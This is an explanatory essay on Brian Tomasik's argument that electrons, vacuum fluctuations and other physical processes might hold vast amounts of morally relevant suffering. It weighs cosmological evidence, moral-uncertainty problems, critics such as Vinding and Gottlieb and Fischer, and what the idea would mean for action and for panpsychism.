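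He also argues that total suffering should be greatest at either the smallest or the largest scale. If we plot the total suffering of all things of a given size against their size, a simple curve such as a straight line peaks at one end, so either elementary particles or a single "multiverse-wide brain" would dominate. This works if moral weight grows as a fixed power of size. The number of things that fit into a given volume falls as a power of their size, so weight multiplied by number either rises or falls across the whole range. But a galaxy is far bigger than a brain and a much worse candidate for a mind. If moral weight climbs steeply up to brains and then drops, total suffering can peak at a middle scale, as the total amount of chess played in the universe presumably does.

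### After the last atom decays

Tomasik argues that physics would outweigh intelligent computation in the long run even if an atom's weight were far below 10^-70. He generously assumes that intelligent computation continues for 10^200 years, the longest estimate he found for how long protons and neutrons could take to decay. On the picture he uses, space after that still contains about 10^-9 joules of energy per cubic metre, and vacuum fluctuations keep creating short-lived "virtual" particles. He presumes these have some weight if ordinary particles do. He stops counting when a fluctuation sets off a new big bang, after about 10^(10^(10^56)) years.

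That number takes some unpacking. 10^(10^56) is a 1 followed by 10^56 zeros, and the number of years is a 1 followed by 10^(10^56) zeros. The ratio of vacuum years to years of intelligence is

10^(10^(10^56)) / 10^200 = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200)

and taking 200 away from an exponent that large makes no noticeable difference.

Tomasik thinks this should also worry people who reject his graded view and hold that a thing either is conscious or isn't. They can't be certain that a pair of virtual particles isn't conscious. Suppose they put the probability that it is at 10^(−10^(10^55)). Multiplying that by the number of years gives 10^(10^(10^56) − 10^(10^55)), which is again hardly different from the number of years itself.

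A ratio of durations leaves out a lot, including how many minds exist in each period, how much happens in the vacuum each year, how much weight each event has, and whether the events are bad on balance. Including most of these factors would not change the result. If every atom in the observable universe were a human mind for the full 10^200 years, they would live 10^280 human-years, and the vacuum would still outweigh them with a weight per year of just over 10^(280 − 10^(10^56)). Even the weight that halves with every atom is far above this threshold. The argument fails, however, if the weight is exactly zero, as it would be with Muehlhauser's cut-off, or if pleasant and unpleasant events count equally and cancel out exactly.

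The estimated wait until a new big bang is also less certain than it looks. *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (Carroll and Chen, 2004) gives the number as a probability, not a length of time. The physicists estimated a chance of 10^(−10^(10^56)) that a tiny region of cold, empty space would fluctuate into inflation, the burst of rapid expansion thought to have started our universe. Turning this into a waiting time is reasonable, since the choice between seconds and years makes no difference at this scale. But Carroll and Chen, who cared only that the chance wasn't zero, offered the number as a minimum for one particular model and wrote that the true probability might well be larger, in which case the new big bang would come sooner.

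Tomasik chose a cutoff to be conservative, because the old universe continues after a new one begins, and its vacuum years are infinite. If each existing universe produces another after every long wait, the ratio of big bangs to long waits approaches 1/2 (1/1, 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on), which leaves his result practically unchanged. But he worries that the answer might depend on the order of counting.

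### Does anything happen in empty space?

Ten years after his calculation with Chen, Carroll co-wrote a paper that undermines it. *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, 2014) argues that, under certain assumptions, nothing fluctuates in de Sitter space. This is the empty, endlessly expanding space that our universe approaches if dark energy (whatever is speeding up its expansion) stays constant.

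Their argument depends on what "fluctuation" means. Strictly speaking, a vacuum fluctuation is a spread in the possible results of a measurement. It has observable effects, such as a small force between two metal plates, but it isn't an event. For something to fluctuate over time, either the quantum state has to change or a device has to record a series of different results. Such a device must start in a "ready" state, out of equilibrium with its surroundings. As space expands, matter and radiation disappear over the horizon, and what remains settles into an unchanging state that contains no such device, although a particle detector placed there would register particles for a while.

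Boddy and colleagues keep vacuum fluctuations and deny only that they happen in time. Tomasik has the impression, though he says he isn't sure, that their proposal eliminates virtual particles altogether. Their actual view is just as bad for his argument, because a state that never changes contains no processes for him to call conscious.

The proposal depends on two assumptions that nobody can currently check. The first is that the universe has infinitely many possible states, so disturbances can spread out and never come back. If the number were finite, the universe would eventually return close to every earlier state, and real fluctuations would recur. The second is that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Empty space might still fluctuate in theories where quantum states collapse at random, or where particles have definite positions in addition to the quantum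 state.

Tomasik accepts that if the proposal is right, his case is "less of a slam dunk", but he adds that lifeless matter still outnumbers minds and should go on changing long after intelligence has died out. That may be true, but his own calculation allowed intelligence to last as long as protons and neutrons might. Under that assumption, lifeless matter no longer far outlasts intelligence, and his case again depends entirely on the number of atoms and the weight of each.

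If space does fluctuate forever, then once in a very long while particles would come together by chance to form a working brain with false memories. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann. Tomasik gives 10^(10^50) years as the time until the first one, which implies about 10^(10^(10^56) − 10^50) of them before a new big bang. So somebody who cares only about human minds and rejects panpsychism would also conclude that fluctuations matter more than everything else.

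When a theory implies that nearly everyone with experiences like ours is a Boltzmann brain, most cosmologists treat that as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. If it were true, we couldn't trust the memories and observations that led us to believe it. Tomasik at first drew a similar lesson. He changed his mind in 2015 because he had come to favour anthropic decision theory, in which a decision-maker considers what it would be best for all their copies to do, not which copy they probably are. This approach can guide our actions if there are many Boltzmann brains, but it doesn't restore our reasons for believing the cosmology that predicts them.

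### A universe that may not last

Carroll and Chen warned that their discussion might become irrelevant if dark energy turned out to change over time. In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, presented results suggesting that dark energy is weakening. According to Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced". The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that they have misinterpreted the result.

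Physicists usually want a deviation of five standard deviations, or 5 sigma, before they announce a discovery. The combined evidence for changing dark energy once stood at 4.2 sigma, but it fell to 3.2 when the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated its measurements of exploding stars. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the set of exploding stars and the model they used. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant evidence for change in DESI's data alone, and 2.8 sigma when those data were combined with measurements of the afterglow of the big bang. Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also points to change, and Quanta Magazine's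 *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes the Dark Energy Survey's final results as not quite fitting the leading theory. These results make a constant dark energy less secure than it was in 2014, but far from refuted.

How a change in dark energy would affect the far future depends on the model. In one model that Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) examined in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, expansion stops about 11 billion years from now and the universe collapses when it is about 33 billion years old, so there would be no age of empty space. But *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) also describes a future in which dark energy fades without changing sign and the universe lasts forever. If dark energy faded away completely, space would cool towards absolute zero, and the heat that drives the fluctuations in Carroll and Chen's calculation would disappear.

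None of this would change Tomasik's sum much if one simply multiplied probabilities by stakes. Suppose new data made a collapse 99.9999 per cent likely. Multiplying by the remaining one-in-a-million chance of an endless future would subtract only 6 from an exponent that has about 10^56 digits. The proposal by Boddy and colleagues would make similarly little difference. The result would stay the same whatever astronomers discovered, which may make the argument look robust but also means that its numbers no longer depend on evidence.

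### How many subjects are there?

Tomasik raises two further doubts that also affect the present-day sum. He thinks it reasonably likely that we live in a simulation run by another civilisation. To save computing power, its designers would probably simulate minds in detail but most physics only superficially, filling in the particles when someone in a laboratory examines them. Most of the 10^80 atoms would then not exist. The universe containing the computer would presumably have plenty of physics too, but we would not know how much.

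The other doubt comes from quantum field theory. Many physicists, Carroll among them, think the world consists of fields, and that an electron is a ripple in a single electron field extending through all of space. If so, it isn't clear whether to count 10^80 subjects or one. One could also count regions much smaller than an atom. A hydrogen atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and the Planck length, below which distance may lose its meaning, is about 10^-35 metres. Each atom therefore has room for some 10^75 cells of that size, and all the atoms together for 10^155. Physics doesn't determine which of these three counts to use.

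Tomasik could weigh the amount of activity in a field instead of counting subjects, but he has no way to measure morally relevant activity. He admits that adding up separate parts is "ultimately" misguided, because the universe is one whole, but says he has no better method than adding up the parts and the larger systems they form.

### Human or electron as the unit

So far the weight of an electron has been a fixed but unknown number. One could deal with the uncertainty by averaging over possible weights. For example, someone might think it equally likely that an electron has 10^-60 or 10^-100 of a human's weight, and compare 10^80 electrons with 10^10 humans.

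| Unit | Whose total | If an electron is 10^-60 of a human | If an electron is 10^-100 of a human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | Electrons | 10^20 | 10^-20 | about 5 × 10^19 |
| Human = 1 | Humans | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Electron = 1 | Electrons | 10^80 | 10^80 | 10^80 |
| Electron = 1 | Humans | 10^70 | 10^110 | about 5 × 10^109 |

The electrons outweigh the humans by a factor of about five billion when a human is the unit, but changing the unit to an electron makes the humans outweigh the electrons by an even larger factor, although your beliefs haven't changed. Tomasik discusses this problem in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, also on Reducing Suffering. The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a careless calculation makes it always seem better to swap the one you have.

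Tomasik says the problem has a solution when the uncertainty is about facts. If moral weight were the number of neurons firing in certain pleasure centres, and we didn't know that number for elephants, we could measure everything in firing neurons and get one answer. But if we are unsure which moral view to hold, each view has its own scale. Multiplying all of a view's values by a thousand can change which view dominates the average, even though the view still ranks actions in the same order. He thinks there is no correct way to convert between the scales.

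*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this and defends comparisons that start from our own experience, which we know directly. Fixing human welfare as the unit tends to favour other animals, and it would favour electrons even more. In the example above, a one-in-a-billion chance that an electron weighs 10^-60 would be enough for the electrons to matter more in total. This approach makes sense if there is a fact about how much of what we feel is also present in an electron, but Tomasik denies that there is such a fact.

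Tomasik points out that the basic argument from numbers still holds, because it assumes one exchange rate between atoms and humans and then multiplies. That's correct, but it helps only someone who has settled on a rate, and he hasn't given one. He also can't argue that the stakes would be so high if electrons suffered that we should act as though they do. People who think consciousness is an all-or-nothing fact can make that argument, because their uncertainty is about the world.

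### Wagers, and harms that may not add up

Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven made it rational to believe in God. Tomasik calls the corresponding argument about matter the "panpsychist wager" and says that nobody should take such wagers at face value. People can invent any number of them, each based on a different consideration that supposedly outweighs everything else, and a new discovery can overturn any of them. Vinding adds that every wager has possible counter-wagers. For example, believing in God might raise the chance of eternal suffering, and concern for electrons might distract people from extreme suffering and so lead to more of it.

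Tomasik nevertheless thinks physics is a better case than a wager picked at random, because he reached it by combining views he already held with the most widely accepted forecast for the universe. This is a fair defence of the sum over atoms, if one shares his premises. It is weaker for the sum over empty space, which also assumes that the vacuum contains events, that those events have weight, and that dark energy will behave as expected for longer than anyone can test. Parodists have to exaggerate very little. The philosopher Marcus Arvan's April Fools' Day post of 2018, for instance, imagines 10^2500 years of cosmic misery and suggests the thought of a new singularity after 10^(10^(10^56)) years as a possible cure.

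One can also refuse to add up harms in this way. Vinding mentions a lexical view, on which no number of tiny discomforts in electrons, whether 10 or 10^80, could be worse than a single case of extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionaries, where a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B whatever the later letters are.

The view faces a well-known objection. Imagine a long row of pains, each slightly milder than the one before, from torture down to a pinprick. If no number of pinpricks can be as bad as the torture, then the row must contain two neighbouring pains where no number of the milder one is as bad as a single case of the other. Many people find that hard to believe because they could barely tell the two pains apart. Still, an atom with a weight of 10^-70 is much further from torture than a pinprick is, and some people will accept a sharp break somewhere in a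 gap that large.

Vinding also suggests that people who reject a strict lexical rule could reach much the same priorities because suffering in particles is so improbable. They would need extreme confidence that particles don't suffer. Even at odds of one in a billion, 10^80 atoms amount to an expected 10^71 sufferers, so the weight of each would have to be tiny too. A lexical rule also wouldn't stop Boltzmann brains from affecting priorities, because some of them would be in agony.

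## What the conclusion would mean for action

People who try to reduce suffering in the far future worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond what has existed on Earth. They usually assume that the universe is almost entirely lifeless. A civilisation that spread through space and turned matter into computers could then create vast numbers of minds able to suffer at least as much as animals do, in places where nothing suffers now.

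In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes that most of the energy a civilisation could harness may not be "dead", because it may already contain a great deal of suffering. Settlers might find ways to reduce that suffering, so people who want less of it might look more favourably on the growth of human intelligence. But physics would presumably contain happiness too, and people who care mainly about happiness might want to create more physical activity. If so, those who want less suffering could see the growth of intelligence as even worse than they would if physics contained no suffering.

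What to do depends on how much somebody can change, not just on the size of the total. Suppose again that an atom matters a trillion trillion times less than a person. Ten billion people then matter as much as 10^34 atoms, or about 17,000 tonnes of hydrogen. The Sun fuses some 600 million tonnes every second. At that weight, human welfare matters very little compared with a single star, but nobody can currently do anything about the Sun.

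### What a civilisation could change

One possible lever is the amount of activity. Tomasik wonders whether temperature would make a difference, and turns to Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

minimum heat = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang, it is a hundred times lower, so the same energy could allow a hundred times as many erasures. Tomasik mentions the computer engineer Wei Dai's suggestion that advanced civilisations might save energy by dumping their waste heat into black holes.

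Whether cold computers would mean more suffering in physics depends on what one counts. If every erased bit counts, cold computers would allow more suffering. If the jostling of atoms counts, cooling matter would mean less. Tomasik notes that if moral weight is proportional to energy, the conservation of energy may mean that nobody can change the total. He also asks whether an operation counts again when a computer runs it backwards, as some very efficient designs would. He leaves these questions open, and experiments couldn't answer them, since people can agree on all the physics and still disagree about which quantity matters.

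It is even harder to see how anyone could improve the "welfare" of atoms. Nobody could look after them individually, because each overseer would have to consist of many atoms. Tomasik therefore considers replacing one kind of process with another on a large scale. If the Sun contains more pain than asteroids do, for example, a civilisation might speed up the conversion of solar matter into heavy metals. He also suggests that dense stars may contain less suffering than diffuse ones. He calls the task almost absurd at present, because it is hard to imagine which basic processes are more like suffering than others. His guesses are also easy to reverse. If electrons suffer when they are close together, a dense star should be worse than a diffuse one.

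In Tomasik's long-run sum, almost all physical events happen after the last minds have gone, so a permanent change to physics would matter far more than any of this. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space falls into a lower-energy state, destroying almost everything people value. He says he is not proposing it, and that the new state might contain more suffering.

Tomasik argues that even if any permanent change will happen sooner or later anyway, our descendants' choice would matter for an astronomical number of years before then. The change could happen without them because, if empty space fluctuates forever, chance will eventually assemble a superintelligence that does whatever they might have done. If several permanent changes are possible, whoever acts first also decides which one happens. But Tomasik isn't confident that our descendants would choose well. He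 thinks many people would be glad to make physics bigger and livelier, and that our descendants might stir up a far future that would otherwise have been fairly peaceful.

Tomasik's advice for the present is modest, and one could reach it without considering whether electrons suffer. He says we should generally avoid policies that are good only on particular assumptions about sentience or physics, leave most of these questions to people in the far future, and try to make the world wiser and more cooperative in the meantime.

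### When nobody can tell help from harm

Gottlieb and Fischer doubt that electrons give us any reason to act differently, even if they have moral standing. They consider pair annihilation, in which an electron meets its antimatter counterpart, a positron, and both disappear, leaving two photons. Physicists cause this in particle accelerators, and hospitals use it for PET scans. If electrons have welfare, annihilation looks like death. On one theory, death is bad for you if it deprives you of a good future and good for you if it spares you a bad one. Nobody knows whether electrons fare well or badly overall, so we can't tell whether annihilation harms or benefits them.

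Gottlieb and Fischer hold that if pain is bad, it is bad for any being that feels it, including an electron. But we have no idea what would cause an electron pain, because its motion fits pleasure as well as it fits pain. They compare electrons to sentient aliens we could never reach. It would be fitting to care about such aliens, but they would be irrelevant to our decisions. Conscious plants would be relevant, because we can predict to some extent what will harm a plant.

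Tomasik considered a similar argument in a 2006 email about Ng's paper. He suggested that our expected effect on the welfare of lifeless matter might be zero, because we have no idea what it is like to be a rock. Arepo, a commenter on the forum Felicifia, turned this into a rule that when you have no information, you should assume the things you don't know have equal expected value. Tomasik now thinks this reasoning stops too soon, because a little more thought might reveal that happiness and suffering in physics aren't perfectly balanced. He suspects that people stop there because they don't want to discover that they should spend their lives helping atoms. He adds that anyone who gives suffering more weight than happiness already has a way to break the tie.

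Suppose a unit of physical activity contains an expected amount *h* of happiness and *s* of suffering, and that suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness (this *k* has nothing to do with Boltzmann's). Adding one unit then changes the total value by

*h* − *k* × *s*

If *h* and *s* are equal and *k* is 2, adding activity is bad and removing it is good, so Tomasik is right that the unknowns don't cancel out for him.

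But this only helps him choose between more activity and less. To choose between the Sun and an asteroid, or between an electron-positron pair and the photons that replace it, he would have to know which contains more activity of the kind that matters. And people who weigh happiness and suffering equally still have no reason to prefer more activity or less.

Tomasik's other answer, that further thought might help, works better on his own view of consciousness than on Russellian panpsychism. Studying and reflecting on physics could change which processes we sympathize with, but it probably couldn't reveal a hidden fact about what electrons feel. People might also reach different answers. Because the numbers are so large, a very slight reason to think stars are worse than asteroids could outweigh every ordinary good, and a slightly better reason to think the opposite could then reverse the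 conclusion.

Gottlieb and Fischer expect the reply that, given how many electrons there are, we should at least spend heavily on finding out what is good for them. They answer that this argument depends on some kind of maximising decision theory, which is controversial. The chance of success also seems vanishingly small, since we don't know how to begin. Most people can reasonably accept this answer, but a strict maximiser can't, because a vanishingly small chance may still be worth taking when the stakes are high enough.

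Ordinary decisions raise similar doubts, because their distant effects are also hard to predict. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding is sceptical of the idea that we have no clue which actions will make the long-term future better or worse, but he argues that someone who accepts it could still work to reduce suffering by relying on virtues rather than forecasts. Similarly, someone who has no idea how their actions affect electrons can still have good reasons to help an injured animal.

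### A parliament of concerns

Tomasik says he doesn't want to play with elegant theories while predators eat animals alive, but he also doesn't want to ignore what could be immense suffering in strange places. His solution resembles the "moral parliament" that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which moral view is right. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible you find it, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

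Tomasik uses this idea to divide his attention, resources and donations. He suggests giving 10 per cent to higher animals, especially in nature, and 25 per cent to insects and other creatures that are less certain to be sentient but exist in enormous numbers. He gives 40 per cent to digital minds that may exist over the coming billions of years, and the remaining 25 per cent to the most speculative cases, such as fundamental physics. When a policy would help one group and hurt another, he imagines a compromise in which each side keeps what it values most and gives way on the rest.

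Under this arrangement, physics doesn't receive all the effort, as it would if Tomasik simply added up the numbers. He doesn't want to conclude that all our efforts should go to "the suffering neutrinos and gluons". The arrangement also fits his belief that there is no correct exchange rate between moral views, since the delegates can bargain without one. He says it has helped him take panpsychism seriously, because he no longer worries that thinking about suffering in physics will draw him away from animals.

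The drawback is that the huge numbers lose most of their influence. Physics gets at most a quarter of Tomasik's resources whether the universe contains 10^80 atoms or 10^90, and another person could use the same method and give it 1 per cent. Tomasik can accept this because he thinks morality reflects what people deeply care about. He says that argument is not the only reason he cares about physics. He writes that he and a water droplet are both collections of molecules that take in influences from their surroundings and respond to them, and that noticing this makes him feel a little empathy for the droplet.

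It is hard to say how the last quarter could be used, though. Tomasik gives writing his essay as an example. Until someone has an idea of which processes are worse, people can do little for electrons except think and write about them.

### Whether to spread the idea

Even writing about suffering in electrons might do harm by Tomasik's standards. Most people give suffering less extra weight than he does, so if they became convinced that electrons matter, they might want more physical activity. Suppose everyone agreed that a unit of physical activity contains 1.1 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Someone who counts suffering double would value that unit at −0.9 and want less such activity, while someone who counts the two equally would value it at +0.1 and want more.

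Tomasik gives several reasons to promote concern for physics anyway. If physics is bad enough that even a typical person would judge it bad overall, more concern should lead people to reduce it. If people who want less suffering raise the subject first, they can influence how others think about it. Nearly everyone could support reducing suffering while keeping the same amount of physics, which may be possible, though he expects changes in the amount to matter much more. He also thinks discussing moral questions is generally good. Finally, future superintelligences might come up with the idea on their own, in which case he thinks talking about it now would mainly help today's altruists make wiser choices.

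On the other side, a typical person might conclude that physics contains more happiness than suffering, or that people could make it so, and then support creating more of it. People who value existence, complexity or beauty for their own sake would also tend to want more. Tomasik thinks it may be easier to create physics than to get rid of what already exists. He says he is unsure whether raising the issue would do more good than harm, but on his own assumptions, staying silent looks safer. If a typical person is about as likely to see net happiness as net suffering, and creating physics is easier than removing it, the harm done by people who want more physics would outweigh the good done by people who want less.

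Vinding worries that campaigns for electrons might distract people from extreme suffering and lead them to dismiss everyone who works on suffering as absurd or crazy. He considers futures containing astronomical numbers of obviously tormented beings a less speculative risk than suffering in simple systems, and one much more likely to involve the worst kinds of suffering. He doesn't claim that thinking about particles makes things worse overall, only that his counter-wager should be considered too.

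Vinding's point should matter even to someone who fully accepts Tomasik's long-run sum, and who might therefore consider harm to animals or digital minds negligible compared with suffering in empty space. If the people most concerned about suffering lose their credibility, they will also have less influence over what a future civilisation does to physics.

The idea invites mockery. On April Fools' Day, D0TheMath (2022), in *Every moment of an electron's existence is suffering*, made a case for helping electrons, using the tests that effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good, apply to possible causes. D0TheMath reasons that even if panpsychism has only a 1 per cent chance of being true, 10^80 electrons still amount to 10^78 in expectation, and hardly anyone is helping them. Ball (2022), in *more on effective altruism longtermism*, called the post "the definitive rebuttal"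 of the movement's approach. Ball was already a critic, so this is weak evidence that concern for electrons drives supporters away, but it shows how easily an opponent can use the idea against the movement.

### Does the result count against panpsychism?

If panpsychism implies that electrons matter morally, some people will take that as a reason to reject panpsychism. The implication also depends on sentientism, the view that conscious beings have moral standing, so they could reject sentientism instead.

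Gottlieb and Fischer think a Russellian panpsychist can accept that electrons matter. They compare panpsychism with the philosopher David Lewis's modal realism, which holds that every possible world is as real as ours. Lewis replied to his critics that incredulity isn't an argument, and that his theory was worth accepting despite its conflict with common sense. Such a theory is harder to accept if it changes how we should live. Mark Heller, for instance, argued that modal realism would make it permissible to let children drown when we could save them. Gottlieb and Fischer say panpsychism has no comparable consequence, because we can't tell what helps or harms an electron. They conclude that panpsychism may therefore be worth accepting, even if it also conflicts with common sense.

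This makes the defence of panpsychism depend on our ignorance of what hurts electrons. If someone found out, panpsychism would imply that we have demanding obligations, and by this reasoning it would become less believable. But the discovery would hardly be evidence that electrons feel nothing.

Roelofs and Kuske call the situation "disquieting", because there may be a vast realm of things that matter, but not radical, because all we can do is carry on. They think it would count against panpsychism if it suddenly overturned our practical lives, but that it would also be odd if believing the whole world is conscious changed nothing. They expect mostly moderate changes, such as more confidence that insects have moral standing. Zakeri (2024), in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?*, agrees with Gottlieb and Fischer that we have no reason to treat particles differently, but uses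 other arguments. Zakeri also considers versions of panpsychism on which the universe and every object in it are conscious. On these versions, we have duties to animals and plants, because we can partly tell what hurts them, but none to inanimate things.

Morozov uses reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our theories and our considered judgements until they fit together, and finds good reasons for both panpsychism and sentientism. He asks us to imagine a slime, a primitive jelly-like creature that may or may not feel pain, and says it would be prudent to limit what we do to it. Since we know just as little about the experiences of particles, he argues, we should limit our dealings with them too. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude from the same ignorance that we have no reason to change anything.

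Caution can guide us only when we have some idea which option is safer. Morozov's comparison fails because we can leave a slime alone, and we have some reason to think that doing so is safer for it. We can't avoid disturbing electrons, since even breathing moves countless electrons, and we have no reason to think an undisturbed electron is better off.

Morozov also considers whether panpsychists could accept a much wider ethics. He names this option after the Manichaeans, followers of an ancient religion who believed that even walking on the ground or working in the fields hurt nature. The option may sound less strange now that many people accept duties to protect the environment, but Morozov points out that those duties mostly rest on the interests of people and animals, whereas a panpsychist would have to show that lifeless things matter for their own sake. He concludes that the moral problem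 is a serious but not decisive objection to panpsychism. He adds that it may help explain why so many people find the view hard to accept.

The moral result bears more directly on Tomasik's own view because he lets moral feelings decide how widely to apply the word "consciousness". By his method, someone who thinks the matter through and still finds concern for electrons absurd has a reason not to call electrons conscious.
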